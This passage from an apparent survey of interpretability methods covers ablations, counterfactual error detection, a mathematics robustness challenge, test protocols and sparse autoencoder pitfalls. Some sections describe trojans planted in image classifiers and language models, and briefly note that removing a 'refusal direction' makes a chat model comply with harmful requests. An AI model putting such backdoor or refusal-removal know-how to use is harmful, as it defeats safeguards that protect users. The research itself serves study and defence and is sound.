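Hierarchical heads may predict nesting because the models use them to nest. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions, which removes any tracking of violations but leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

A transformer can, in principle, still check nesting after this ablation. With even attention, a first layer can compute the share of closing brackets up to each position and detect where they are in the majority. A second layer can then average over the positions to detect whether this happened anywhere. Since the task does not require uneven attention, the ablation tests whether a particular model needs its attention patterns.

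The result depended on the type of head. Some hierarchical heads always attend more to violations. Models with these heads rejected fewer of the test strings after the ablation, as expected. Other hierarchical heads, which the researchers call sign-matching, attend more to violations only if the last bracket is at a violation. Every test string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the last bracket is never at a violation, and sign-matching heads attend more to the other positions. Models with these heads rejected more of the test strings after the ablation, so they followed the nesting rule better without the attention pattern that had predicted they would follow it.

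Flattening all the heads at once doesn't show which were responsible. But the team got the same contrast, with smaller effects, when they flattened one head at a time and when they replaced each head's attention with its average pattern. They suggest that sign-matching heads are either a by-product of learning to nest or components that malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are remnants of early training, because the heads were more common in models trained with weight decay, which tends to remove unused components.

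The contrast depends on classifying heads by their behaviour on the test strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on the test strings. When the researchers instead classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as a prediction requires, the ablation tended to reduce nesting for both types. The experiment therefore shows that a pattern can accompany a rule and still interfere with it, but not that the signs an evaluator would see beforehand usually interfere.

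In the 59 English models with the predictive head, removing the head's attention pattern changed the models' use of the grammatical rule by less than one percentage point on average. On this evidence, the head predicted the behaviour but was not necessary for it, although another component may have compensated for the removal.

Li and colleagues also found that flattening the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, even in models whose behaviour on unfamiliar strings changed a great deal. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. The researchers suggest that models have backup circuits that work on familiar strings but become unreliable on others. If so, a component may matter on unusual inputs even if ablating it has no effect on ordinary ones.

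The weak correlation may also be partly due to the experiment's design. If an ablation turned a nesting model into a counting model, its accuracy on familiar strings would stay the same, because both rules give the right answer on all of them. The practical warning still applies, because an evaluator with only ordinary inputs could not detect the change either.

### Checking whether an answer came from the usual computation

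Huang and colleagues worked with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with eight billion parameters. They wanted to know whether a particular answer was correct, on five tasks:

- name the person who is mentioned only once in a sentence like those about Mary and John;
- say whether a price lies between two limits;
- name the country of a city;
- answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark with 57 subjects;
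- obey an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, starts from an account of how the model solves a task, usually one proposed in earlier research. For the sentences with names, the account is that the model works out whether the unrepeated name came first or second, then outputs the name at that position. The position is an intermediate variable, *V*. The researchers search the activations for a small set of directions that carry *V*. The search has succeeded if copying the values along those directions from one run into another changes the answer as the account predicts. For this search, they use examples that the model answered correctly, which form the verified set.

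Suppose the model reads a new sentence, "Mary and John were working at the school. John decided to give a book to", and answers "Mary". If it used the computation in the account, its activations should contain the value "first". To check, the researchers take a verified sentence such as "Tom and Anna were working at the office. Tom decided to give a pen to", for which *V* is "second" and the answer is "Anna". They copy the directions for *V* from the new run into this one. The model should now answer "Tom", the name in first position. They repeat this with *k* verified sentences and calculate

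score = (1/*k*) × (number of swaps that produce the expected answer)

If 18 of 20 swaps produce the expected name, the score is 0.9, which suggests that the usual computation produced the answer "Mary". If only 11 do, the activations carry no clear value of *V*, so the answer was probably produced another way and is more likely to be wrong. Another version of the score, used for tasks where the answer is hard to pick out of the text, averages over the probabilities of the output words.

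The expected answer after a swap can come from the new sentence or from the model's answer to it. The model's answer is the more useful source, because someone who can work out the position from the sentence already knows the right name. But if the model computes the wrong position clearly and answers accordingly, the swaps will succeed and the wrong answer will get a high score. The method is therefore suited to errors in which the usual computation breaks down.

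*Value probing* is a cheaper alternative. The researchers train a linear classifier to read *V* from the same directions and use the probability of the most likely value as the score:

score = largest probability among the possible values of *V*

If the classifier gives "first" a probability of 97 per cent and "second" 3 per cent, the score is 0.97. If it gives them 55 and 45 per cent, the score is 0.55. A low score means that the activations lie near the border between two values or outside the range the classifier has learned. Calculating the score requires no swaps, but the classifier can be confident about activations that would not work in a swap.

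### Ten changes to the prompts

The team compared these methods with two common alternatives. One uses the model's confidence, meaning the probabilities it gives to the words of its answer. The other is a probe that learns to predict whether the answer will be right, using activations at the end of the prompt. The AUC-ROC is the probability that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one.

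For each task, the researchers changed the prompts in two ways that should not affect the method of solving it. These ten sets of prompts are out-of-distribution relative to the mechanism, whether or not the model's training data contained similar text. Counterfactual simulation gave the best results on eight of the ten sets and, on average, improved the AUC-ROC by 13.84 per cent over the earlier methods. The table shows seven of the changes, with the best version of the confidence score in each row.

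| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before → after | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: other currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names: written in Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Countries: prompt in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Countries: misleading examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
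| MMLU: extra misleading option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The advantage is large for names and prices, where researchers know the steps of the computation well, but much smaller for MMLU. Questions about law and algebra have little in common beyond the multiple-choice format, so the account covers how the model selects an option but not how it works out the answer. On ordinary MMLU questions, confidence scored 0.810 and counterfactual simulation 0.785. Confidence was also clearly better on the longer Harry Potter passages.

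Another experiment shows that confidence can become less reliable when the examples in a prompt lower the model's accuracy. The model saw two examples of cities from one country and then had to name the country of a city from elsewhere. With two Vietnamese cities, it got 89 per cent right, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both had an AUC-ROC of about 0.93. With two cities from Suriname, its accuracy fell to 72 per cent and the best confidence score fell to 0.739, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931. With examples from five other countries, the confidence results were mostly between these two, while counterfactual simulation never fell below 0.916. This pattern is more convincing than a single comparison, because the task stayed the same while the examples became more harmful to accuracy.

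Value probing was inconsistent, reaching 0.870 on the price questions with added typing errors but only 0.611 for Chinese names. Evaluators with little computing power might still consider it, since counterfactual simulation multiplies the computation needed for a normal answer by the number of swaps. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers for training, which helps when a model rarely fails.

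The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes the methods look more practical than they would be in everyday use. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of wrong answers and wrongly flags 20 per cent of right ones. If five answers in 100 are wrong, it will flag four of them along with 19 right answers. Fewer than one in five of the flagged answers would be wrong.

The methods can score an answer only after the model has processed the input, so they flag likely errors but do not discover new failure modes. Huang and colleagues also chose changes because they lowered accuracy, so ordinary testing had already revealed these failures.

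### Does a useful sign have to be a cause?

Huang and colleagues conclude that only the features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably indicate how it will behave. They found that many features predicted errors on familiar prompts, but few still did on changed prompts, and those few were features that affected the answer. The conclusion is plausible, because if a feature only happened to accompany right answers on familiar prompts, there is no particular reason to expect it to do so on others.

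Li and colleagues argue that a sign need not be a cause. They compare their approach to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to tolerance of painkillers. Dyeing someone's hair would not change that tolerance, but hair colour can still help a doctor predict it. Similarly, attention that tracks violations could be a trace of having learned to nest, even if applying the rule doesn't require it. They call their position instrumentalist, after the view in philosophy of science that theories should predict observations and need not describe the hidden reality behind them.

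Huang and colleagues' best evidence comes from training the same kind of probe on causal features, meaning activations that carry the intermediate variable, and on activations that carry only background information. The causal features did clearly better on seven of the ten changes and had a higher average AUC-ROC (0.78 against 0.68). But the difference was negligible on two changes, and the background features did better when the researchers reworded the sentences with names (0.749 against 0.665). These results support a preference for causal features, but not the claim that other features cannot be reliable.

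Causal influence is not enough for prediction either. Huang and colleagues found representations in earlier layers that strongly affected the answers but poorly predicted whether those answers were correct. They think the model computes these representations easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. A step that always succeeds doesn't help predict failures, even if the task depends on it.

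Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies were designed. Li and colleagues compared many models on the same strings, so a sign only had to differ between models that had learned different rules. Huang and colleagues compared many answers from one model, so a sign had to follow changes from one input to the next. A by-product of training can distinguish two models without being any use for predicting a particular answer.

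The two studies also tested for causes differently. Li and colleagues flattened attention patterns and measured how much worse the model performed, which can miss a component that has a backup. Huang and colleagues copied a value from one run into another, which can reveal an influence even if the model could work without it. A feature might therefore count as a cause in one study but not in the other.

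Researchers could settle the matter by combining the designs. They would train a varied population of models and collect internal signs that predict behaviour equally well under familiar conditions. They would then use both kinds of intervention to find which of these signs influence the answers. Finally, they would fix their predictions and test them on models trained with new settings and on several new kinds of input. If the signs without influence lost accuracy faster, causal analysis would be worth the effort for prediction. If both groups stayed equally accurate, an evaluator could use whichever signs are easiest to measure. A third possibility, which would fit the existing results best, is that causal influence matters for predicting single answers but not for comparing models.

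### A competition on robust mathematical answers

Both studies used tasks that researchers already understood well. A competition now under way applies the same idea to difficult mathematics. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can solve a problem correctly and then fail when someone changes the problem's wording or numbers. Participants have to predict which correct answers are robust to such changes. The problems come partly from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), an annual contest for AI systems.

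Each case consists of a problem, a model that solved it and a type of change to the problem. The label is 0 if the model gets most of the changed versions wrong, and 1 otherwise. The organisers plan to drop unclear cases, such as those where the model doesn't consistently solve even the original problem.

To generate the changed versions, mathematicians write each solution as a short program. In one geometry problem, the task is to find a length from the three sides of a triangle. The program computes the answer from the sides, so the organisers can insert new numbers and still know the correct result. Other changes rename the variables, add irrelevant information or typing errors, or move the problem to a different setting. Some versions leave out a necessary premise, so the correct answer is that no solution exists.

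Strong models fail on some of these versions. In examples the organisers selected, GPT-5.2's success rate on one problem fell from 100 to 60 per cent after rewording, and typing errors lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60 to 30 per cent on another. Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 100 to 10 per cent on a problem with a missing premise. These selected examples don't show how common such failures are.

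Štefánik and colleagues tested two simple methods on one eight-billion-parameter model. A probe on the activations at the last word of the input classified up to 58.37 per cent of cases correctly, and a method that tracks the model's uncertainty as it reasons reached up to 69.23 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The results varied by 7.5 and 10.13 percentage points respectively, so the probe may be little better than guessing. Both figures are also somewhat optimistic because each is the best result among several types of classifier.

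The uncertainty method performed best here, whereas in Huang and colleagues' results causal features usually did better than confidence. But the probe here was not based on any account of how the model solves the problems, and no such account exists for olympiad mathematics. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what evaluators can do without knowing the mechanism than of how much knowing it would help.

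Participants in the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* may use activations, weights, output probabilities or anything else they can measure, so a winning entry won't necessarily involve interpretability. It might also succeed by recognising which model produced the answer. According to the challenge's website, the comparison is between a top-ranked model that passed all the robustness checks and one that failed at least one, and the validation data will include every type of model in the test. If some models are brittle on most problems, a method could beat guessing by learning to recognise those models. The training settings in the bracket study were a similar shortcut. A fair baseline would therefore include the model's identity and the problem's difficulty, and an internal method would have to do better than both.

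The organisers plan a hidden test of 30 unpublished problems with at least eight models, or about 240 cases. For a method that is right 70 per cent of the time, chance alone could move the score by about six percentage points either way. The true uncertainty is larger because cases that share a problem are not independent, so small differences between the leading entries will mean little. As of early October 2026, the competition has no final results. Its website says submissions close on 25 October, and the organisers plan to publish the final ranking on 1 December.

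## Checking a prediction against behaviour

The AIMO challenge keeps its final problems hidden, so participants can't adjust a prediction after seeing the result. A team that tests its own prediction lacks this safeguard. Because it chooses the inputs, decides what counts as a failure and usually wants to be right, it can bias the test without noticing. A good test protocol limits this bias and helps to distinguish between explanations that predict the same failure.

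Suppose a model reads emails and reports the date of a meeting. Researchers find an attention head that copies a date from the email into the answer, apparently whichever date comes last. In most emails, that is the meeting date. The head should cause an error when another date follows the meeting date, as in "We meet on 4 May. Ann is back from holiday on 9 June."

### Writing the prediction down first

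Before running the model on the test emails, the team writes down the prediction and the scoring rule. They predict that the model will answer "9 June". Other mistakes, such as answering "4 June" or refusing, do not count. The team will test 200 emails and drop the hypothesis unless the model fails on them at least ten percentage points more often than on the controls.

A wrong hypothesis can pass more easily if the team leaves such choices open until it has seen the answers. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn about "researcher degrees of freedom", the many small decisions about which data to collect, exclude or combine. Suppose a wrong hypothesis has a 5 per cent chance of passing under any one scoring rule. If the team can choose afterwards among five independent rules, the hypothesis's chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.95^5, or about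 23 per cent. Real scoring rules overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5 per cent.

A written prediction can still be too vague to be proved wrong. Leavitt and Morcos show how to make one more specific, with an example about neurons that respond to a single feature, such as curves. The claim that these neurons are "the foundation" of a network can't be tested, because it is unclear what it would rule out. Researchers can test whether a network contains such neurons, but the neurons might exist without contributing to its accuracy. A better prediction is that ablating them will reduce accuracy.

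In their strongest version of the prediction, accuracy should fall on round objects, in proportion to how selectively the ablated neuron responds to curves. This version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network represents curves by combinations of neurons. If so, ablating the right combination should do more damage than ablating single neurons. For the emails, a similarly strong prediction would be that errors become more common as the head attends more to the wrong date. The rival could be that a second date causes errors wherever it appears.

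### Building the emails and their controls

The team should produce the emails without looking at the model's answers. Someone who tries emails and keeps only the ones the model gets wrong can eventually collect 200 failures for almost any hypothesis. Using a program that fills in templates, or a writer who has no access to the model, avoids this. Some emails will turn out to be ambiguous, and these can be removed as long as the person removing them doesn't know how the model answered.

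The matched control puts the same two sentences in the opposite order, so the last date is now the right answer: "Ann is back from holiday on 9 June. We meet on 4 May." If the model makes errors because there are two dates, or because it tends to pick the later calendar date, it should do about equally badly on both versions.

This control leaves at least one other explanation open. The targeted email mentions the meeting first, so a model that overlooks opening sentences would produce the same pattern. A second control, "We meet on 4 May. Ann is back from holiday soon", keeps the meeting first and removes the competing date. Gurnee and colleagues used alternatives to "@@" for a similar purpose in the line-breaking experiment.

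The team can also vary the strength of the trigger, for instance by mentioning 9 June once, twice or three times after the meeting. If each mention draws some of the head's attention away from 4 May, errors should increase with the number of mentions. In Nainani and colleagues' tests of GPT-2, each extra mention of the receiver reduced the right name's lead. A steady trend is less likely to occur by chance than a single difference, although a model that prefers the most frequent date would also produce such a trend.

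To show that existing tests miss the failure, the team has to search them for the trigger. If only four of a benchmark's 1,000 emails mention another date after the meeting, a high score is compatible with the prediction. If 200 do and the model gets nearly all of them right, the prediction is probably wrong. The search takes little effort, so it makes sense to do it before writing any new emails.

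### What the counts show

Suppose the model fails on 50 of the 200 targeted emails and on 10 of the 200 controls. The team also runs a black-box search, a program that repeatedly rewrites emails to make the model less likely to give the right date, using only the model's outputs. The search has the same budget as the internal analysis. It produces 200 emails for the final test, and the model fails on 30 of them. All these numbers are invented.

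For two failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each from *n* emails, the usual approximate 95 per cent interval for the difference is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

| Comparison | Failure rates | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted emails and matched controls | 25% and 5% | 20 points | about 13 to 27 |
| Targeted emails and black-box search | 25% and 15% | 10 points | about 2 to 18 |

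The comparison with the controls shows that the position of the other date matters. About 10 of the 50 failures would probably have happened anyway, and the order of the sentences accounts for the rest. This doesn't show that looking inside the model was necessary, because a person who guessed that models tend to use the last date in a text would have written the same emails and found the same 50 failures.

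The comparison with the search measures how much the internal analysis helped. The interval excludes zero, so the analysis probably did produce more failures per email, but the advantage could be as small as two points. The comparison is fair only if both methods get the same resources, counting the work of finding the head as well as the final 200 emails. If a specialist spent two weeks and 50,000 runs of the model finding the head, the search should get 50,000 runs and two weeks of a skilled tester's time.

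Sharkey and colleagues consider this kind of contest, against strong alternatives and on tasks nobody hand-picked, the most demanding test of an interpretability method. They note that such contests are still uncommon and that the methods have not been consistently useful in them. They argue that without such contests, researchers may end up with methods that work only on simple tasks under favourable conditions.

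The team should also read the 30 emails that the search found. If most of them mention a later date, a careful reader could have discovered the same failure mode without knowing about the head. If they fail for 30 unrelated reasons, the search found more kinds of failure, while the analysis found one kind that people can describe, and an evaluator might reasonably want either result.

Both intervals assume that the emails are independent, which is rarely true of emails made from templates. Suppose each set of 200 consists of ten templates with 20 emails each. Emails from the same template tend to fail together, and this widens the interval by a factor of

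√(1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *m* is the number of emails per template and *r* is the correlation between their outcomes. With *m* = 20 and *r* = 0.2, the factor is about 2.2. The intervals become roughly 5 to 35 points for the controls and −7 to 27 for the search, so the advantage over the search is no longer clear. Fresh wording therefore adds much more evidence than further emails from the old templates.

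### Intervening on the named component

The counts measure how the model responds to emails, but the hypothesis is about a particular head. To test the head's role, the team neutralises it and runs the emails again. If the hypothesis is right, failures on the targeted emails should drop towards the control rate of 5 per cent. However, the head also supplies the right date in ordinary emails, so neutralising it may cause new errors. Activation patching is more precise. The team saves the head's activations from the matched control, where it copies "4 May", and inserts them while the model reads the targeted email. If the head causes the failure, the model should now answer "4 May".

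Interventions can also put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, producing odd results unrelated to the hypothesis. Repeating the intervention on several other attention heads shows how much of the change in behaviour is specific to the head being tested.

Such interventions supported the account of the biography classifier and refuted the one about cryptographic keys in GPT-2.

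Researchers often choose what to ablate by looking for features whose activity rises and falls with the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested how well this works on eleven tasks in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They predicted in two ways whether ablating a single feature would make the model's answer more or less likely. One method used a probe to extrapolate from how the answer's probability varied with the feature on ordinary prompts. The other used the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each activation.

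Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases and the probe in 17 to 35 per cent. The probe probably did worse than chance partly because it read only the last position of the prompt, so it predicted no change for features active only earlier. In an example the team picked afterwards as an illustration, Gemma 2 completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature ranked first by activity on ordinary prompts barely changed this probability, but ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403.

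A close association between a feature and a failure is not enough to predict what will happen when someone removes the feature. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to choose features and a separate 1,755 to measure the effects. A team that chooses and tests a component on the same failures will overestimate the component's importance.

The team can also test the prediction on other models. If several models fail on the emails but only one of them has the head, the cause is probably something they share, such as the training data. The failure is then more general than the team thought, and the explanation based on the head is weaker. Mu and Andreas reasoned this way when the blue water misled several networks and the igloo misled only one.

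### Real failures with wrong explanations

A prediction can come true for a reason other than the one that the team had in mind. Suppose the team gives its account of the head a probability of 0.3 before the test, and the account makes the predicted result 80 per cent likely. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that there is only one rival account, under which the result has probability *q*. After the result comes in, the probability of the team's account is

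(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × *q*)

| Result | Rival account | *q* | Probability of the team's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many failures on targeted emails, no controls tested | Any second date confuses the model | 40% | 0.46 |
| Many failures on targeted emails, few on controls | Any second date confuses the model | 5% | 0.87 |
| Many failures on targeted emails, few on controls | A different head copies the last date | 80% | 0.30 |

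Without controls, the result leaves the team's account slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Running the uncontrolled test on 2,000 emails instead of 200 would measure the failure rate more precisely, but it would hardly change the probability that the account is right, because confusion about dates would explain a precise failure rate as well as a rough one. Adding the reversed emails raises that probability to 0.87, because confusion about dates gives no reason to expect the model to do better on them. A good control is a test for which the most plausible rival explanations predict a different result.

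The last row shows the limit of behavioural tests. If another head copies the last date in the same way, the model will give the same answers to every email, so only an intervention on the named head can distinguish the two accounts. Lee and colleagues describe this as a common problem, in which several distinct features may appear to influence the same behaviour and there is no principled way to decide which is the cause. They think many current claims about mechanisms lack a stable component, predictable effects from interventions or clear criteria for success.

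A failed prediction is informative too. If the targeted emails do not cause an unusual number of errors in the test without controls, the probability of the team's account falls from 0.3 to about 0.13, using the same formula with 0.2 in place of 0.8 and 1 − *q* in place of *q*. The starting value of 0.3 is a guess, and starting at 0.1 would give only 0.64 after the well-controlled result, but the comparison between tests does not depend much on this choice.

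The 20-point difference is enough reason to warn users about emails with a later date, even if the account of the head is wrong. Whether that account is correct matters when an evaluator wants to repair the model or predict failures on inputs that look quite different, such as a contract with several deadlines.

### Counterexamples to supposed reasoning features

Rival explanations are also a problem earlier, when researchers decide what a feature responds to. Several teams have reported sparse autoencoder features that represent reasoning. An evaluator who believed these reports might predict that a model will reason badly on problems that don't activate such a feature.

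Researchers usually find reasoning features by comparing texts that work through a problem step by step with texts that don't. But the two groups also differ in wording, because worked solutions are full of phrases such as "wait" and "let us consider". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) set out to disprove that these features represent reasoning. They studied 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, using six open models. For each combination, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text.

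For every feature, they found the words that activated it most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They measured the effect as

*d* = (average activation with the words − average activation without them) / standard deviation

Depending on the configuration, 45 to 90 per cent of the features became more active by at least *d* = 0.2, conventionally a small effect. In the 14 configurations that used Gemma 3 and DeepSeek models, 23 to 66 per cent of the features showed a large effect, of 0.8 or more. These figures somewhat favour the explanation that the features respond to words, because Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words, counted the strongest effect, and compared the result with unaltered text. Inserting unrelated words would have shown how much of the effect comes from disturbing the text.

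The researchers ran a harder test on the features that did not respond to inserted words. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, examples of what activated each feature. Gemini proposed a description of the feature, then wrote two kinds of counterexample over up to ten rounds. The first was text that contained no reasoning but was meant to activate the feature. It counted if it pushed the feature above half of its highest activation on the original passages. The second was a reasoning passage rephrased to keep the feature from activating. It counted if the feature stayed below 5 per cent of that maximum.

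None of the 248 features passed, and the verdict was high-confidence for 236 of them. Many responded to typical opening phrases, such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", whether or not any reasoning followed.

This is strong evidence against treating any of these features as a clean detector of reasoning. It doesn't show how often the features fail on ordinary text, because Gemini only had to find a few exceptions. Gemini also made the final judgement on its own counterexamples. Running the procedure on a feature with an undisputed meaning, such as one for French text, would help show whether any feature can pass. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features and accept that reasoning may be spread over many.

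The experiment measured activations, not wrong answers, so it tests only the premise of a prediction, which makes it useful as a preliminary check. It took about three hours per configuration on a single graphics processor, which is little time compared with building a behavioural test around a feature that actually responds to the phrase "Let's break down".

### Faults planted on purpose

When a failure arises naturally, researchers don't know its true cause, so they can't be certain whether an explanation is right. They can avoid this problem by creating the cause themselves. In small networks, they can write the weights by hand or translate a simple program into them, so that the mechanism is fully known. In larger networks, they can plant a fault during training. They then know which inputs trigger it, but not how the network computes the wrong answer.

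In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve faults, known as trojans, in the image classifier ResNet50. They altered a small share of the training images, gave them a wrong label, and trained the network further.

| Trigger | Share of training images | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted picture | 1 in 3,000 | Smiley face makes any image a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
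| Texture of the whole image | 1 in 3,000 | Jellybean texture makes a piggy bank a "ruler" | 82–100% |
| Real object already in the image | 1 in 1,500 | Fork makes any image a "cicada" | 31–43% |

The researchers first tried 16 existing methods that highlight the parts of an image that matter most for the network's answer. They made the task easy by using images that already contained a pasted trigger, but most methods still struggled to beat a simple edge detector. Leavitt and Morcos had already warned that many such highlights look almost the same when random weights replace the network's trained ones. The only method that consistently beat the edge detector covers up parts of the image and records how the output changes, so it doesn't use the network's internals.

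The main test involved nine methods that look for a trigger without any such images. Most generate pictures that push the network towards the wrong class, and one searches for natural images that do so. For each fault, the team produced 100 pictures with each method and kept the ten that worked best. A thousand people, in ten groups of 100, then tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. Nine of the groups each saw the pictures from one method, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine.

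People chose correctly 49 per cent of the time with the best single method, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42 per cent of the answers came from real recognition. People did best when they saw the pictures from all nine methods, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance. None of the methods reliably helped people identify the textures.

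For some of the pictures, Casper and colleagues found the ten neurons near the end of the network that most increased the score of the wrong class, and generated images that activated them. These images helped people less than images generated directly from the output for that class. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that the neurons with the strongest effect often respond to things unrelated to the fault. This matters for predictions from single neurons. The baseball and the shark came from a similar kind of analysis, so such successes may be less typical than they look.

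The network also contained four secret faults, triggered by a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The triggers worked on between 18 and 40 per cent of images. Identifying them was part of a competition, and *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the guesses of five entries. Two entries named all four triggers. An entry that used the automated copy-and-paste method from 2022 found only the spoon.

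One of the two successful entries turned words into directions in the network's activation space and measured how strongly each direction increased the score of the wrong class. It then looked for words that the faulty network was more sensitive to than an ordinary network trained on the same kind of images. The other entry trained an image generator to produce triggers and also compared the faulty network with a clean one. This comparison is a large advantage because it removes everything both networks learned. A company that adapts a public model can make the comparison because it still has the original, but an evaluator who receives a single model usually can't.

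Participants in both tests also knew which wrong answer to look for, and in the survey the right trigger was always among the options. Someone who examines a new model has neither kind of help. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that planted faults may also be easier to find because this sort of training creates an unusually strong link between the trigger and the wrong answer. However, the people in the survey were members of the public, and specialists might have learned more from the same pictures.

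Language models add a difficulty, because many inputs other than the planted trigger can produce the planted output. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition in which the best entries recovered the planted triggers about as well as randomly sampled sentences did. Finding some input that produced the harmful text was much easier. Researchers have since planted whole objectives in language models, and these may have no single trigger to recover.

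## Why predictions from internal findings fail

A prediction based on a model's internals can be wrong in two ways. In a false alarm, the model handles the inputs that were predicted to cause failure as well as it handles the controls. In a missed failure, the model fails on inputs that the analysis gave no reason to test. False alarms waste effort, but running the targeted cases reveals them. Missed failures are worse, because nobody writes the test that would reveal them and an evaluator who trusts the analysis may stop looking. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability.

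### Features that depend on the training text and the random seed

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of features from a model's activations on a collection of text. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane et al., 2024) tested how much the choice of text matters, using the refusals of a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Earlier research had found a "refusal direction" in such models. Researchers compute it by subtracting the average activations at the end of harmless instructions from the average at the end of harmful ones. Removing this direction makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, so a useful dictionary should contain a feature close to it.

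The team trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on 400 million tokens, one on web text and the other on chatbot conversations. They then tried to rebuild the refusal direction from each one's features. They needed more than 32 web-text features to do better than a single chat feature. The web-text feature closest to the refusal direction seemed to respond to any mention of harm, including words such as "bomb", while the closest chat feature was mostly active at the end of a harmful request. On a set of 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat feature also suppressed more refusals than removing the web-text feature.

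Someone who had only the web-text dictionary might conclude that mentions of harm trigger refusals and predict that the model will refuse to explain how bomb disposal robots work. That prediction would be a false alarm if refusals depend on the whole request. Kissane and colleagues did not test such predictions, but their results show how an evaluator could be misled without noticing. On chat data, the dictionary trained on chat accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in the activations and the web-text one for 75 per cent, a difference too small to suggest that a feature was missing. An evaluator can check for this problem by training a second dictionary on text that resembles the planned test inputs and seeing whether the feature behind the prediction is still there.

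Kissane and colleagues trained only one autoencoder on each dataset, so chance may explain part of the difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured the role of chance by training two autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a unique partner in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. Every feature has one vector that detects it and another that writes it back into the activations. They counted a feature as shared if both vectors led to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means two vectors point the same way.

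In a small model, Pythia-160M, the two dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their features. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30 per cent. When the researchers trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had a clear meaning, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. If a failure depends on a feature like that, the random seed could determine whether an evaluator finds it. Older types of autoencoder and those trained for longer were more consistent.

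More training data also makes an autoencoder's features more consistent between runs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared small training runs on Gemma 2 2B with a reference run on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million. Yet even the smallest run preserved the model's next-word predictions almost as well as the reference did. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct a model's activations accurately even when another run would not learn the same features.

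Ghosh and colleagues cite research that supports a milder interpretation of this instability. It found that the unstable features carry little information individually and together cover much the same part of the activation space from one dictionary to another. Two dictionaries may therefore divide much the same space into different features. That is reassuring for someone who uses the whole dictionary, but less so for someone whose prediction depends on one feature. The evaluator can repeat the analysis with another seed and derive the test inputs again. If both dictionaries lead to the same test inputs, the prediction doesn't depend on which features the autoencoder happened to learn.

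### Features that stay inactive when they should respond

Researchers usually work out what a feature means by reading the texts that activate it most. These texts may all be harmful requests, but they don't show whether the feature responds to every harmful request or only to some. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this on an autoencoder with a million features for Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated it and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is

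sensitivity = (new texts that activate the feature) / (all new texts)

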